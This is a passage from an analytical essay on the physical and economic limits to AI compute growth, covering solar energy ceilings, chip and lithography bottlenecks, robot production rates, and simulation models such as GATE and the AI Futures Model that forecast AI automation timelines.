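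The factories that make all this also take energy to build. Normally that energy hardly matters, because a smelter runs for decades and the energy is spread over a huge amount of metal. But in an economy growing at 0.1 a day, the average machine is only ten days old and has produced little, so the energy used to build it matters much more. For the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries, including this energy lowers the maximum growth rate from 35 to 20 a year. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories lowers it further to 16 a year, or one doubling every 16 days.

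Binder's other designs, with shorter lines or no batteries, double in 9 to 23 days. Even if every step in the supply chain added a twelve-day delay, doubling would take at most about a month.

Some of the technology isn't yet in use on a large scale. The film relies on perovskite tandem cells, which stack two very thin light-absorbing layers and which manufacturers don't yet mass-produce. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and their catalyst has so far lasted hundreds of hours in tests, well short of a year. Binder also relied on the AI model Claude to work out how light each factory could be and how quickly robots could build it. When he used the amount of capital in today's factories instead, the doubling time rose to 32 days, before allowing for delays.

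The system also needs many robots. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that laying out the panels and batteries for a single 1 GW data centre would take 30,000 people, though a simpler layout might need only a few thousand.

Even if this estimate were far too optimistic, energy would still not be the main limit. If 16 days were ten times too short, solar power would double in a little over five months, while the whole economy in Binder's analysis takes seven months to double on today's energy mix. Chips, robots and other complicated machines would then be more likely to limit growth.

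### How much energy the Earth could supply

Growth this fast would soon run out of land. Binder calculates that his panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts (TW) if they covered all land, roughly 330 times the 18 TW of power the world now uses in all forms. At one doubling every 16 days, growing from 18 TW to 6,000 TW would take four and a half months.

Forethought estimates that energy on Earth could support about five orders of magnitude more AI computation, and part of that estimate is a 3,000-fold increase in energy capture. If that increase applies to all the energy people use now, the total would be 54,000 TW, which looks far too high. About 173,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth, and roughly 30% of it reflects back into space. Solar farms would have to turn nearly half of the rest, including what falls on the oceans, into electricity.

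The estimate looks much better if it starts from electricity use, which is also how Forethought measures AI's share. The world uses about 3.1 TW of electricity, so 6,000 TW would be about 1,900 times as much. If AI used 10–30% of the 6,000 TW, it would have 20,000 to 60,000 times as much power as at the end of 2025, or 4.3 to 4.8 orders of magnitude more. Five orders of magnitude is therefore about right as a physical ceiling, but slightly generous, because Binder's output per square metre is for sunny places.

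Materials would become scarce well before then. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the panels need, would run out before the panels supplied four times the world's present power use. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. His table implies that the panels would use up all known copper resources after covering a little under 30% of the land, although he writes that copper would become a limit only after they had covered most of it. Aluminium could replace some of the copper.

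Nuclear power needs much less land, but it adds heat to the planet. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight. Using about 70 times as much energy as today would release heat equal to 1% of that, which would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C before any feedbacks. Solar farms mostly avoid this problem because they use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale desert sand does.

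No government is likely to cover its farms, forests and cities with plastic solar film. If solar panels covered a tenth of the land, AI could have 2,000 to 6,000 times as much power as it had at the end of 2025. At today's chip efficiency, that would be enough for slightly more than one GPT-sized jump.

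## Chips and robots: what automating chip production alone could achieve

Chips look like the best industry to automate first, because AI companies spend heavily on them and few firms make them. Nvidia and a few other companies design them, TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. Automating chip production alone would mean that AI and robots do all the work at these companies, the memory makers and their direct suppliers.

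### From design to finished chip

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the data. A final step called advanced packaging joins the two.

Design is probably the easiest step to speed up, since engineers do most of it on computers. Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips every two years while raising the price by 50–100%, so a dollar buys roughly twice as much computation each time. Faster designers would still have to wait for the factory to make their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the logic part leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping.

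Lithography, which prints circuits with light, is the hardest step to expand. ASML can make about 70 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2026, at $300–400 million each. Patel expects it to make only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even if its suppliers expand very aggressively.

Patel also estimates how much AI these machines could support. A gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips), and each wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times. Including the memory and other logic, a gigawatt requires about two million passes. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes nearly 600,000 passes a year. Three and a half machines can therefore supply a gigawatt of chips a year. The world should have about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 GW a year if none of them made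 chips for phones or PCs. That is about ten times the capacity Patel expects American data centres to add in 2026.

ASML can't easily go faster. It has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and some of them do work that very few people know how to do. Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people at the optics company Zeiss work on the mirrors that focus the light. ASML doesn't plan on explosive growth either. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* forecasts sales of €34–39 billion in 2026, up 4–19% from the year before.

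*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, written by a Samsung engineer, estimates that a new factory for advanced chips costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Factories using the newest technology have then needed another one to two years of trial production to reduce the number of faulty chips. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, so a company that wants more computing power usually waits longer for the chip factory than for the data centre.

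Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the main AI chip designers' component spending at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. Memory makers also need EUV machines and account for 40% of ASML's order backlog, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Chips from a new production line go on sale more than a year after the lithography machine arrives.

Packaging shows how fast a simpler step can expand. It was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. TSMC then added capacity so quickly that the shortfall was on course to shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026, according to *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. But chips didn't become easier to get, because memory was now the scarcest part. By April 2026, production equipment and packaging materials were also in short supply,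 according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

In 2025, AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. AI companies can therefore still get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but getting more memory and packaging requires new capacity.

### Labour inside and outside the factory

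Chip factories already employ few people for what they produce. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* show that the company spent 10% of its revenue on staff in 2025. This came to NT$396 billion (New Taiwan dollars), a quarter of it in profit-sharing bonuses. More than half of revenue was profit before tax, so staff made up a little over a fifth of costs.

The official American figure is higher. Labour made up 33% of the cost of making semiconductors and other electronic components in 2023, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Share for Manufacturing*. That category includes many products simpler than AI chips. The share was 18% in 2011, but most of the rise since then happened in a single year, which may reflect a change in the data.

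If TSMC's workers cost nothing, the same spending would produce about a quarter more chips. That equals about five weeks of recent growth in effective compute.

Most of the labour that goes into a chip is done outside the chip factory. In 2025, TSMC paid NT$1,272 billion for buildings and equipment, over three times what it paid its staff, and people at other companies made nearly all of it. Suppose every company in the supply chain spends 20% of its revenue on staff and 60% on suppliers, and keeps 20% as profit. If a chip costs $100, making labour free in the chip factory alone cuts the price to $80. If the direct suppliers also automate and pass on the savings, the price falls to $68. Automating their suppliers as well brings it to about $61, and automating the whole chain brings it to $50.

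Nobody seems to have published an estimate of labour's share along the whole AI supply chain. As a rough indication, *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) cites an estimate that each job in the American chip industry supports 5.7 others. Some of those jobs are in shops and restaurants where chip workers spend their pay, so the figure overstates the labour in the chain. But it also leaves out suppliers abroad, such as ASML's in Europe.

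Cost shares also don't measure how much time automation could save. A fully equipped factory can't run at full capacity without enough technicians, even if their wages are a tiny part of its budget. Karsten and Koslosky report that a shortage of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience delayed new factories in Arizona and Ohio, and that engineers from other industries usually need one to two years of extra training. According to the industry association SEMI, a large factory project can have 10,000 people on site each day, and skilled labour is the biggest constraint on the chip boom. Data centres compete for the same electricians. For the chip-only route, the main benefit of robots may be that factories open sooner.

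Automation might also do little to lower chip prices at first because much of the price is profit. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, while the Dwarkesh Podcast put Nvidia's revenue alone at around $200 billion. A government or an AI company that made its own chips at cost might get several times as many for its money, even without automation.

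### How far spending could rise

AI's computing supply has grown so fast partly because investors keep putting a larger share of world output into it. Patel puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 at about $600 billion, and spending across the whole supply chain at about $1 trillion. That $1 trillion is about 0.8% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

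If the economy grows at its usual pace, spending on AI can therefore rise at most 120-fold, and only if all of the world's output goes to AI, leaving nothing for food or other needs. A more realistic ceiling is far lower. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways, and if all of that went to AI instead, spending on AI would rise 30-fold. Even 10% of output would be extraordinary, and it would mean a 12-fold rise.

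The table converts these ceilings to orders of magnitude and adds the 200-fold gain in energy efficiency that Forethought thinks today's kind of chip could still achieve. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that a gigawatt of AI data centre keeps costing about $50 billion (Patel's figure) and that software does not improve.

| Share of world output spent on AI | Rise in spending since 2026 | Orders of magnitude from spending alone | Orders of magnitude with chips 200 times as efficient |
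|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12-fold | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 30-fold | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 120-fold | 2.1 | 4.4 |

If cheaper production cut chip prices to a quarter of their present level, a gigawatt of data center capacity would cost about half as much, which would add only 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute. Altogether, the chip-only route could provide roughly four orders of magnitude, or a little over one GPT-sized jump.

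Money and electricity would run short at about the same time. If AI companies spent 10% of world output on data centres, they would buy 240 GW of them a year. If the chips lasted three to five years, the data centres running at any one time would use between a fifth and a third of the electricity the world now generates. Patel's limit of 200 GW a year from EUV machines is close to the 240 GW that the money would buy. These three limits come from quite different evidence, so AI probably couldn't grow far beyond them without a larger economy.

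The gain from spending could come quickly. If spending keeps pace with the recent 2.4-fold yearly growth in AI's power use, it will reach 10% of world output in just under three years. EMSNow's *Powering AI* reports an industry forecast that the AI data centre market will grow by 56% a year until 2028. At that rate, spending would take between five and six years to reach the same level. The gain from better chips would take much longer. Energy efficiency has been improving by 40% a year, so a 200-fold gain would take nearly sixteen years unless AI designers sped it up.

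Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3% a year, another tenfold increase in spending takes 78 years. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy with some output going to consumption would double every 26 months, which would shorten this to about seven years. The economy-wide route therefore matters most after spending on the chip-only route has reached its ceiling.

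It is very hard to say whether four orders of magnitude would be enough. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match a human brain spans four orders of magnitude, as much as the whole gain. If current AI is less than one GPT-sized jump from human level, the chip-only route could close the gap, but so might the present growth in spending, with people still doing most of the work. If the gap is two or three jumps, more chips can't close it without better software, a new kind of chip or a much larger economy.

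The same is true of the step from human level to superhuman. One jump might be plenty, since a 10,000-fold increase in computation would also allow thousands of times as many AI researchers to work on software. But if software had stalled because good ideas had run out, the extra researchers would find few new ones. One jump would then fall well short of the four that Davidson and colleagues see room for.

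### Could a shortage of chips hold back everything else?

The Samsung engineer expects even very capable AI to make little difference to chip production in the short term. The engineer defines AGI as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and estimates that AGI and capable humanoid robots together would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% to only 17% or 18% over the next two to three years.

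The reasons are mostly physical. A wafer can take months to go through thousands of steps, and a small change in one step can cause faults hundreds of steps later. Some faults appear only when a factory makes a thousand wafers a day, so engineers can't find them by simulation. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. A lithography machine takes four to five months to assemble, and seven to nine months including installation.

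The engineer says the 20–30% speed-up is a guess based on experience. It also concerns total capacity for advanced chips, which was never the main source of growth in AI's computing power. That power has grown much faster than capacity because each generation of chips is better and AI takes a larger share of production. But both sources have limits, and when they run out, AI's growth will depend on the slow expansion that the engineer describes.

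People who think the world can overbuild chip capacity argue that chip factories are cheap compared with spending on AI. By Patel's figures, the three and a half lithography machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs $50 billion. Dwarkesh Podcast calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could cover everything TSMC invested over the previous three years. Nvidia's revenue that year almost matched what the five largest makers of chip equipment spent on research and investment over 25 years. Buyers this rich could pay suppliers to build far more capacity than expected demand requires.

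On this view, much of the present shortage comes from caution. Chipmakers have lived through many booms and busts, and Patel says each supplier believes in AI a little less than its customers do, so it builds a little less than they ask for. ASML is the only company that can make its machines, but it has never raised its prices by more than the machines have improved. If it charged more and passed some of the money on to its suppliers, they might expand faster.

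Long lead times also don't have to limit the growth rate if companies order early. If a lithography machine takes two years to build and ASML wants to double its output every year, then in a year when it delivers 70 machines it has to start work on 280. That would be expensive, but EUV machines make up only about 2% of the cost of AI data centres. The harder problem is that ASML would already need four times as many people who can make the mirrors.

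If AI could learn what a few hundred technicians in Germany know, that knowledge could be copied, and robots with steady enough hands could do the work in any number of workshops. If the knowledge is mostly manual skill that is hard to put into words, AI would have to rediscover it by trial and error. There is little evidence either way, and this question matters more to the dispute than the price of a factory.

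History suggests that industries can grow much faster than chipmaking does now, but only after a delay. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which demand suddenly soared. American fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year when the country mobilised for the Second World War. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with huge government funding. Both products were far less intricate than an EUV machine, so chipmaking would probably respond more slowly.

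Older technology might help. Patel's interviewer suggested going back to 7-nanometre chips, which factories can make without EUV machines, and pointed out that Nvidia's newer chips are only about three times as fast as its 7-nanometre A100 at the same kind of arithmetic. Patel replied that the industry could go back if computing became valuable enough, but he thought it unlikely because the comparison understates the new chips' advantage. Older chips also use more power for the same work, and power would be scarce too.

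Both sides could be right about different periods. If AI spending reaches its ceiling within three to six years, the delays look decisive against the chip-only route, because a factory that robots start building halfway through that time might not reach full production until the end of it. Over ten or twenty years, overbuilding seems more plausible, because waiting a few years for the first new factories would matter much less. Binder's models describe this longer-term growth, and computing is a tiny part of the economy in them.

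### How many robots the world can make

Both routes need robots to do the physical work, and the world makes very few robots that can do it. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type companies made in 2025 and how fast production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
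| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Humanoids are growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the figure for four-legged robots more, since companies already use those for inspection and security.

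They concluded that if demand for robots suddenly became enormous, the first parts to run out would be precision gears called reducers, which sit between a motor and a joint and turn the motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not be a problem. A simple humanoid needs about six reducers of one type, of which the world makes about three million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about two million. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025, if all of these reducers go to humanoids. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many.

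Gear production should be much easier to expand than chip production. Gear makers work to micrometre rather than nanometre precision and don't need cleanrooms, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think that production could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand soared. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six months.

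Denain and Rivière think that if robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't help build other robots, so they are a reasonable guide to the first few years but probably too low after that.

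Automating chip production alone could require surprisingly few robots. American chip factories and the firms that make their machinery employed 236,000 people in 2023, according to Karsten and Koslosky. If one robot working round the clock replaces four people, as Binder assumes, about 60,000 robots could do all their physical work. Another 250,000 could replace the builders on a hundred large factory sites at the same time. Today's supply of gears would be enough to make all 310,000 robots in under eight months.

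In chip factories, robots' skill matters more than their number. The Samsung engineer points out that the most advanced factories already run automatically, apart from maintenance and repairs, and that a robot that mistook one seal for another could cause enormous losses. Companies would test such robots for months before letting them work on a $300 million machine. Robots would probably help more at earlier stages, by constructing the factory and making parts for the equipment.

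The economy-wide route needs far more robots. Replacing a billion manual workers would take 250 million robots, or 25 years of production at 10 million a year. This route becomes feasible only if robots take over building robots. Forethought notes that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but tentatively estimates that robots building robots could double it in about a year. If production started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, manufacturers would make 250 million robots in under five years.

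## Simulation models that join AI progress to the economy

Energy, chips and robots each limit growth, but over time they also affect one another. Simulation models follow these effects year by year. In these models, each year's AI speeds up research and production, and the proceeds help pay for the next year's AI. Four such models help compare the chip-only route with the economy-wide one, and they differ most in how much of this cycle they include.

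### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model is built around three production functions, which are formulas for calculating output from inputs. They cover goods and services, hardware research, and software research. All three use capital, human labour and effective compute, and AI does a growing share of the tasks in each. Part of the economy's output pays for more capital and chips, while research makes chips and software more efficient. This allows bigger training runs, which lead to the automation of more tasks, and the cycle repeats. Davidson fixed the paths of population and general technology in advance.

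The model measures the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. This gap matters a great deal for the economy-wide route, because growth can help produce human-level AI mainly while AI is between these two levels.

With Davidson's preferred settings, AI reached 100% in about 2040. When the simulation drew each setting at random from a plausible range, the median date was 2045, and the median time from 20% to 100% was 3.6 years. That leaves very little time for economic growth to contribute. Even if output rose by 20% a year throughout, the economy would roughly double. Doubling the number of chips would match less than four months of recent growth in effective compute.

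The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reports that computing and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. With updated inputs, the Full Takeoff Model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, much sooner than before. World economic growth did not speed up in the meantime. The faster progress came from better software and from companies spending far more on chips, which suggests that the forecast depends much more on those two trends than on the size of the economy.

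### GATE: one budget for AI and everything else

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025), an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how much computing power goes into training better AI and how much into running "digital workers". More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, the digital workers raise output, and the planner reinvests some of the extra output.

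AI starts with 10% of tasks. By default, it can do all of them after a training run of 10^36.5 operations, a figure based on comparisons with the human brain and measured at the software efficiency of early 2025. The largest training run at that time used about 5 × 10^25 operations, or about 10.8 orders of magnitude fewer. Letting AI think for longer can make up for about 2.5 of those orders of magnitude, which leaves 8.3 for larger training runs and better software. Once automation starts to rise above 10%, each further tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 15% of tasks.

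On GATE's default settings, one Nvidia H100 chip could replace about 30 million people at the easiest task and roughly a thousand at a task halfway up the difficulty scale, once AI has had enough training to do them. At the hardest task, replacing a single person takes about 30 chips. In GATE, a shortage of chips to run a large AI workforce, which worried Erdil and Besiroglu, hardly matters until automation is well advanced.

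The planner can't expand anything instantly without paying extra. GATE's formulas for these adjustment costs give the following results.

| Yearly additions, as a share of the existing stock | Unit cost of computing, compared with very slow expansion | Unit cost of other capital, compared with very slow expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| 200% | 39 times | 2 times |

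The costs look too high for computing and too low for other capital. AI chip capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which by this formula would make computing roughly twenty times as expensive. AI companies pay a large premium, but Nvidia's revenue in 2025 was only about four times what AI chip designers spent on components. For other capital, the formula implies that an economy could double its power stations and steel mills within a year or so for 50% extra. That economy would be far more flexible than the one in Binder's calculations, where energy output takes several years to double.

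### Fast growth before full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reported at launch that, even before AI can do everything, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times the level at the time, and economic growth could reach 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year. The AI Futures Project cites 2034 as the date of full automation under GATE's median settings.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in the default run can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do about 50–70% of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

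The task model described earlier helps explain this. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and displaced workers move freely to the tasks that remain. With these assumptions, raising automation from 10% to 30% increases the economy's effective labour by at most 90%. If this took three years and capital grew in proportion, output would grow by nearly 24% a year. The rapid growth therefore depends on the pace of automation, rather than on anything special about the 30% mark. AI would have to take over about 8% of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly four times the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimated for American business since 1950.

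The early years of GATE's default run are clearly wrong. The world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, while actual spending across the AI supply chain in 2026 is about $1 trillion. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and it is certain that AI will eventually be able to do all their work. Bringing that date forward by even a few years is therefore worth an enormous sum. Potlogea and Ho take the mismatch as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see obstacles that GATE omits.

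The model has three optional additions meant to make its results less extreme: lower returns to research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't change tasks at all. The first two together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times the real figure. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

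These additions do not account for robots. GATE treats physical and mental tasks alike, so a large enough training run lets AI lay bricks as easily as write contracts. If capable robots were scarce, people would still do many physical tasks, and growth before human-level AI would be slower than even the version with these additions predicts. GATE also leaves out general technical progress, which would make growth faster.

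### Which settings change GATE's results

In its documentation, Epoch AI says GATE's most important settings are the training requirement for full automation, the range of effective compute over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research. It describes the quantitative results as conditional on the model's assumptions rather than as its own forecasts.

The training requirement is extremely uncertain, ranging from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. At the recent pace of tenfold growth a year, reaching the default requirement would take a little over eight years from the start of 2025, close to the 2034 date. The lowest requirement would bring full automation in 2029, and the highest in 2037 if growth could continue that long.

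The range over which automation rises matters more for the economy-wide route. At one extreme, automation starts rising almost immediately and climbs slowly over more than eight orders of magnitude, so the economy has years to grow and pay for more chips. At the other, nearly all the automation comes in the last four orders of magnitude, and human-level AI may arrive before the economy has grown much.

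GATE's treatment of software research may overstate the economy's importance. Research speeds up when the planner spends more on it, but the model does not track AI researchers separately. With the default settings, a tenfold increase in spending makes software progress only 38% faster. Potlogea and Ho note that a software explosion in GATE would require the whole economy to grow by about 1,000% a year. If AI can speed up software research directly, human-level AI could arrive without this growth.

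GATE's default settings also limit total software improvement to four orders of magnitude, compared with Forethought's midpoint of 12. Larger training runs and better software have to supply 8.3 orders of magnitude, so at least 4.3 must come from hardware. Growth in chip capacity during 2025 provided about 0.5, which leaves 3.8, and the chip-only route could provide roughly four. By this rough sum, automating chip production would be just about enough for human-level AI on GATE's assumptions. If the requirement were two orders of magnitude higher, the wider economy would probably have to grow as well. Neither route would be necessary if software could improve by eight orders of magnitude.

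GATE can't show whether growth would take AI from human level to superhuman. In the model, training mainly serves to automate more human tasks, so the computing used for training falls to zero once AI can do them all. Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are likely to be poor close to full automation and afterwards.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates the step to superhuman AI but leaves out the economy. In the first stage, AI takes over all the coding at a leading AI company. The December 2025 version predicts when this will happen mainly from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the second stage, AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. It can then do all the software research itself. In the third stage, it improves itself until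 it becomes superintelligent. The model defines this as being ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In some simulations, AI progresses from fully automated research to superintelligence in only months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more computing power. To see why, the AI Futures Project calculated what would happen if only research taste improved. With the median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before. More chips matter most in the remaining simulations, because software alone can't keep progress accelerating.

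Those extra chips come from a fixed projection, and the AI in the model doesn't design chips, build factories or raise incomes. When the AI Futures Project switched to a projection with slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff, the forecast date for a milestone similar to full coding automation moved about a year later.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, adjusted the results by judgement to allow for what it leaves out.

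| Time from full coding automation to superintelligence | Model's probability | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1–3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Under 3 years in total | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's two main reasons were that AI would also automate hardware research, hardware production and the general economy, and that a company with a vast AI workforce could switch to research that needs fewer experiments, and so fewer chips. Lifland thought the first reason mattered more for the slower cases, and most of the increase does fall between one and three years, when new hardware could start to help.

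The 17-point increase combines the effects of economic growth, better chip design, more chip factories and a change in research methods, so it is not an estimate of the economy-wide route alone. Economic growth probably accounts for the smallest part, because three years is a very short time for heavy industry to expand, as Binder's simulation of energy output showed. Better chip designs could reach the factories sooner, and AI companies could buy a larger share of the chips already in production.

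Later updates have mostly changed how the model measures AI progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on how much revenue it earns. They used revenue as a measure of AI's ability, not as money for buying more chips. In November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI that could replace the best human researchers would arrive in 2027. Their main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company.

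### A simpler model as a check

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, some with very large effects. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that changing one parameter can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether successive doublings in the length of tasks AI can do get easier or harder.

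Kwa built a model with only eight parameters to test whether the main result still held. It starts with AI able to do 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and the share rises as effective compute grows. Kwa chose several assumptions to make progress slower. AI never quite automates all the research, and the tasks that still need people remain complete bottlenecks, so if AI does half the tasks, research goes only twice as fast, however quickly AI does its half.

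Even so, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times as high. These results make it more plausible that AI research could become almost fully automated without faster economic growth. But they aren't independent confirmation, because Kwa based the model on the AI Futures Model and took many inputs from similar work.

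The result also doesn't show that chips are unimportant. Computing power in Kwa's model grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, for a total increase of roughly 300-fold between the start of 2026 and the end of 2032. By then the chip-only route could provide roughly 130 to 300 times as much computing, if AI took between 10% and 25% of world output and chips became 40% more efficient each year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kwa's figure is for the best AI, whose developer could also take a larger share of the world's chips. Still, the growth assumed in Kwa's model is already close to the most that the chip-only route could provide.

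Kwa expects AI to surpass people at research before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A stall would involve both a slowdown in computing around 2030 and a lack of new ideas. A larger economy could help prevent the slowdown in computing, but the model does not include this effect.

### Why none of the models separates the two routes

The table shows how each model represents the three loops and the wider economy.

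| Model | Software loop | Chip technology loop | Chip production loop | Growth of the wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI does research | AI does research | Output pays for chips | AI raises output |
| GATE | Output pays for research | Output pays for research | Output pays for chips | AI raises output |
| AI Futures Model | AI does research | Missing | Missing | Missing |
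| METR's model | AI does research | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The models in the bottom two rows can't compare the routes because AI's work doesn't change their supply of computing. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE include the economy but lack a separate chip industry to automate. In both, when AI does more work, total output rises, and some of it pays for chips. An AI that could run chip factories but not restaurants would have the same effect in GATE as one that could do the reverse, if both did the same share of tasks.

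GATE also leaves out the most important physical advantage of a larger economy, its greater capacity to build. In the model, the extra cost of expanding computing quickly depends only on how fast the stock of computing grows. An economy with ten times as many builders, power stations and machine makers would therefore face the same extra cost as today's, and robots that built chip factories in half the time wouldn't lower it. A larger economy could spend more, but on the default settings this would speed up the expansion only a little. Adding 200% of the existing computing in a year costs nearly eight times as much as adding 100%.

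These models are still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. They show that growth before human-level AI is large only if AI takes over tasks quickly but needs many years to take over the last ones. They also show that updating a few trends in computing and software can move a forecast by a decade. But the size of the boost from the economy remains mostly an assumption, because the modellers had no data from a period when AI had a large effect on growth.

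### A comparison that would separate them

Researchers could extend GATE or the Full Takeoff Model to answer the question directly. They would need to divide the economy into three sectors: chipmaking and its direct suppliers, other heavy industry and energy, and everything else. The cost and delay of building a chip factory would depend on how many machines, workers and robots those industries had. The model would also need separate limits on electricity and robots.

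They could then run it three times with the same AI abilities and the same software research.

- In the baseline run, people keep doing most of the work in every industry, and the economy grows by 3% a year.
- In the chip-only run, AI and robots take over chipmaking and its direct suppliers, while the rest of the economy still grows by 3%.
- In the economy-wide run, they take over work in the other industries too, as soon as they are able to do it.

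The share of output that goes to AI should follow the same path in the chip-only and economy-wide runs. Otherwise, a planner who expected faster growth might spend a larger share on chips, and the comparison would mix the effect of growth with the effect of that larger share. The difference between the baseline and the chip-only run would show what automated chipmaking adds, and the difference between the chip-only and economy-wide runs would show what the rest of the economy adds.

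A rough calculation suggests how much economic growth might speed up AI progress before human-level AI. Suppose output in the economy-wide run grew by 20% a year for ten years. It would then be 4.6 times as large as with 3% growth. If AI took the same share of output, it would have about 0.7 orders of magnitude more computing. That equals eight months of progress if effective compute is growing tenfold a year, or thirteen months if a power shortage has slowed it to fourfold. Five years of fast growth would give about half the gain.

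The gap would be much wider after human-level AI. A second set of runs could start there, with software efficiency frozen, to test whether hardware alone could take AI further. At Binder's illustrative rate of one doubling every 26 months, an automated economy would be about 18 times as large after ten years as one growing by 3% a year, and over 300 times as large after twenty. If AI received the same share of output in both economies, it would have 1.3 orders of magnitude more computing in the automated one after ten years and 2.5 after twenty, which is most of a GPT-sized jump. Researchers would also need a better estimate of how much extra computing improves AI beyond human level, since extra computing has no value beyond that level in GATE, and the AI Futures Model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

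## What forecasters disagree about and what the record shows

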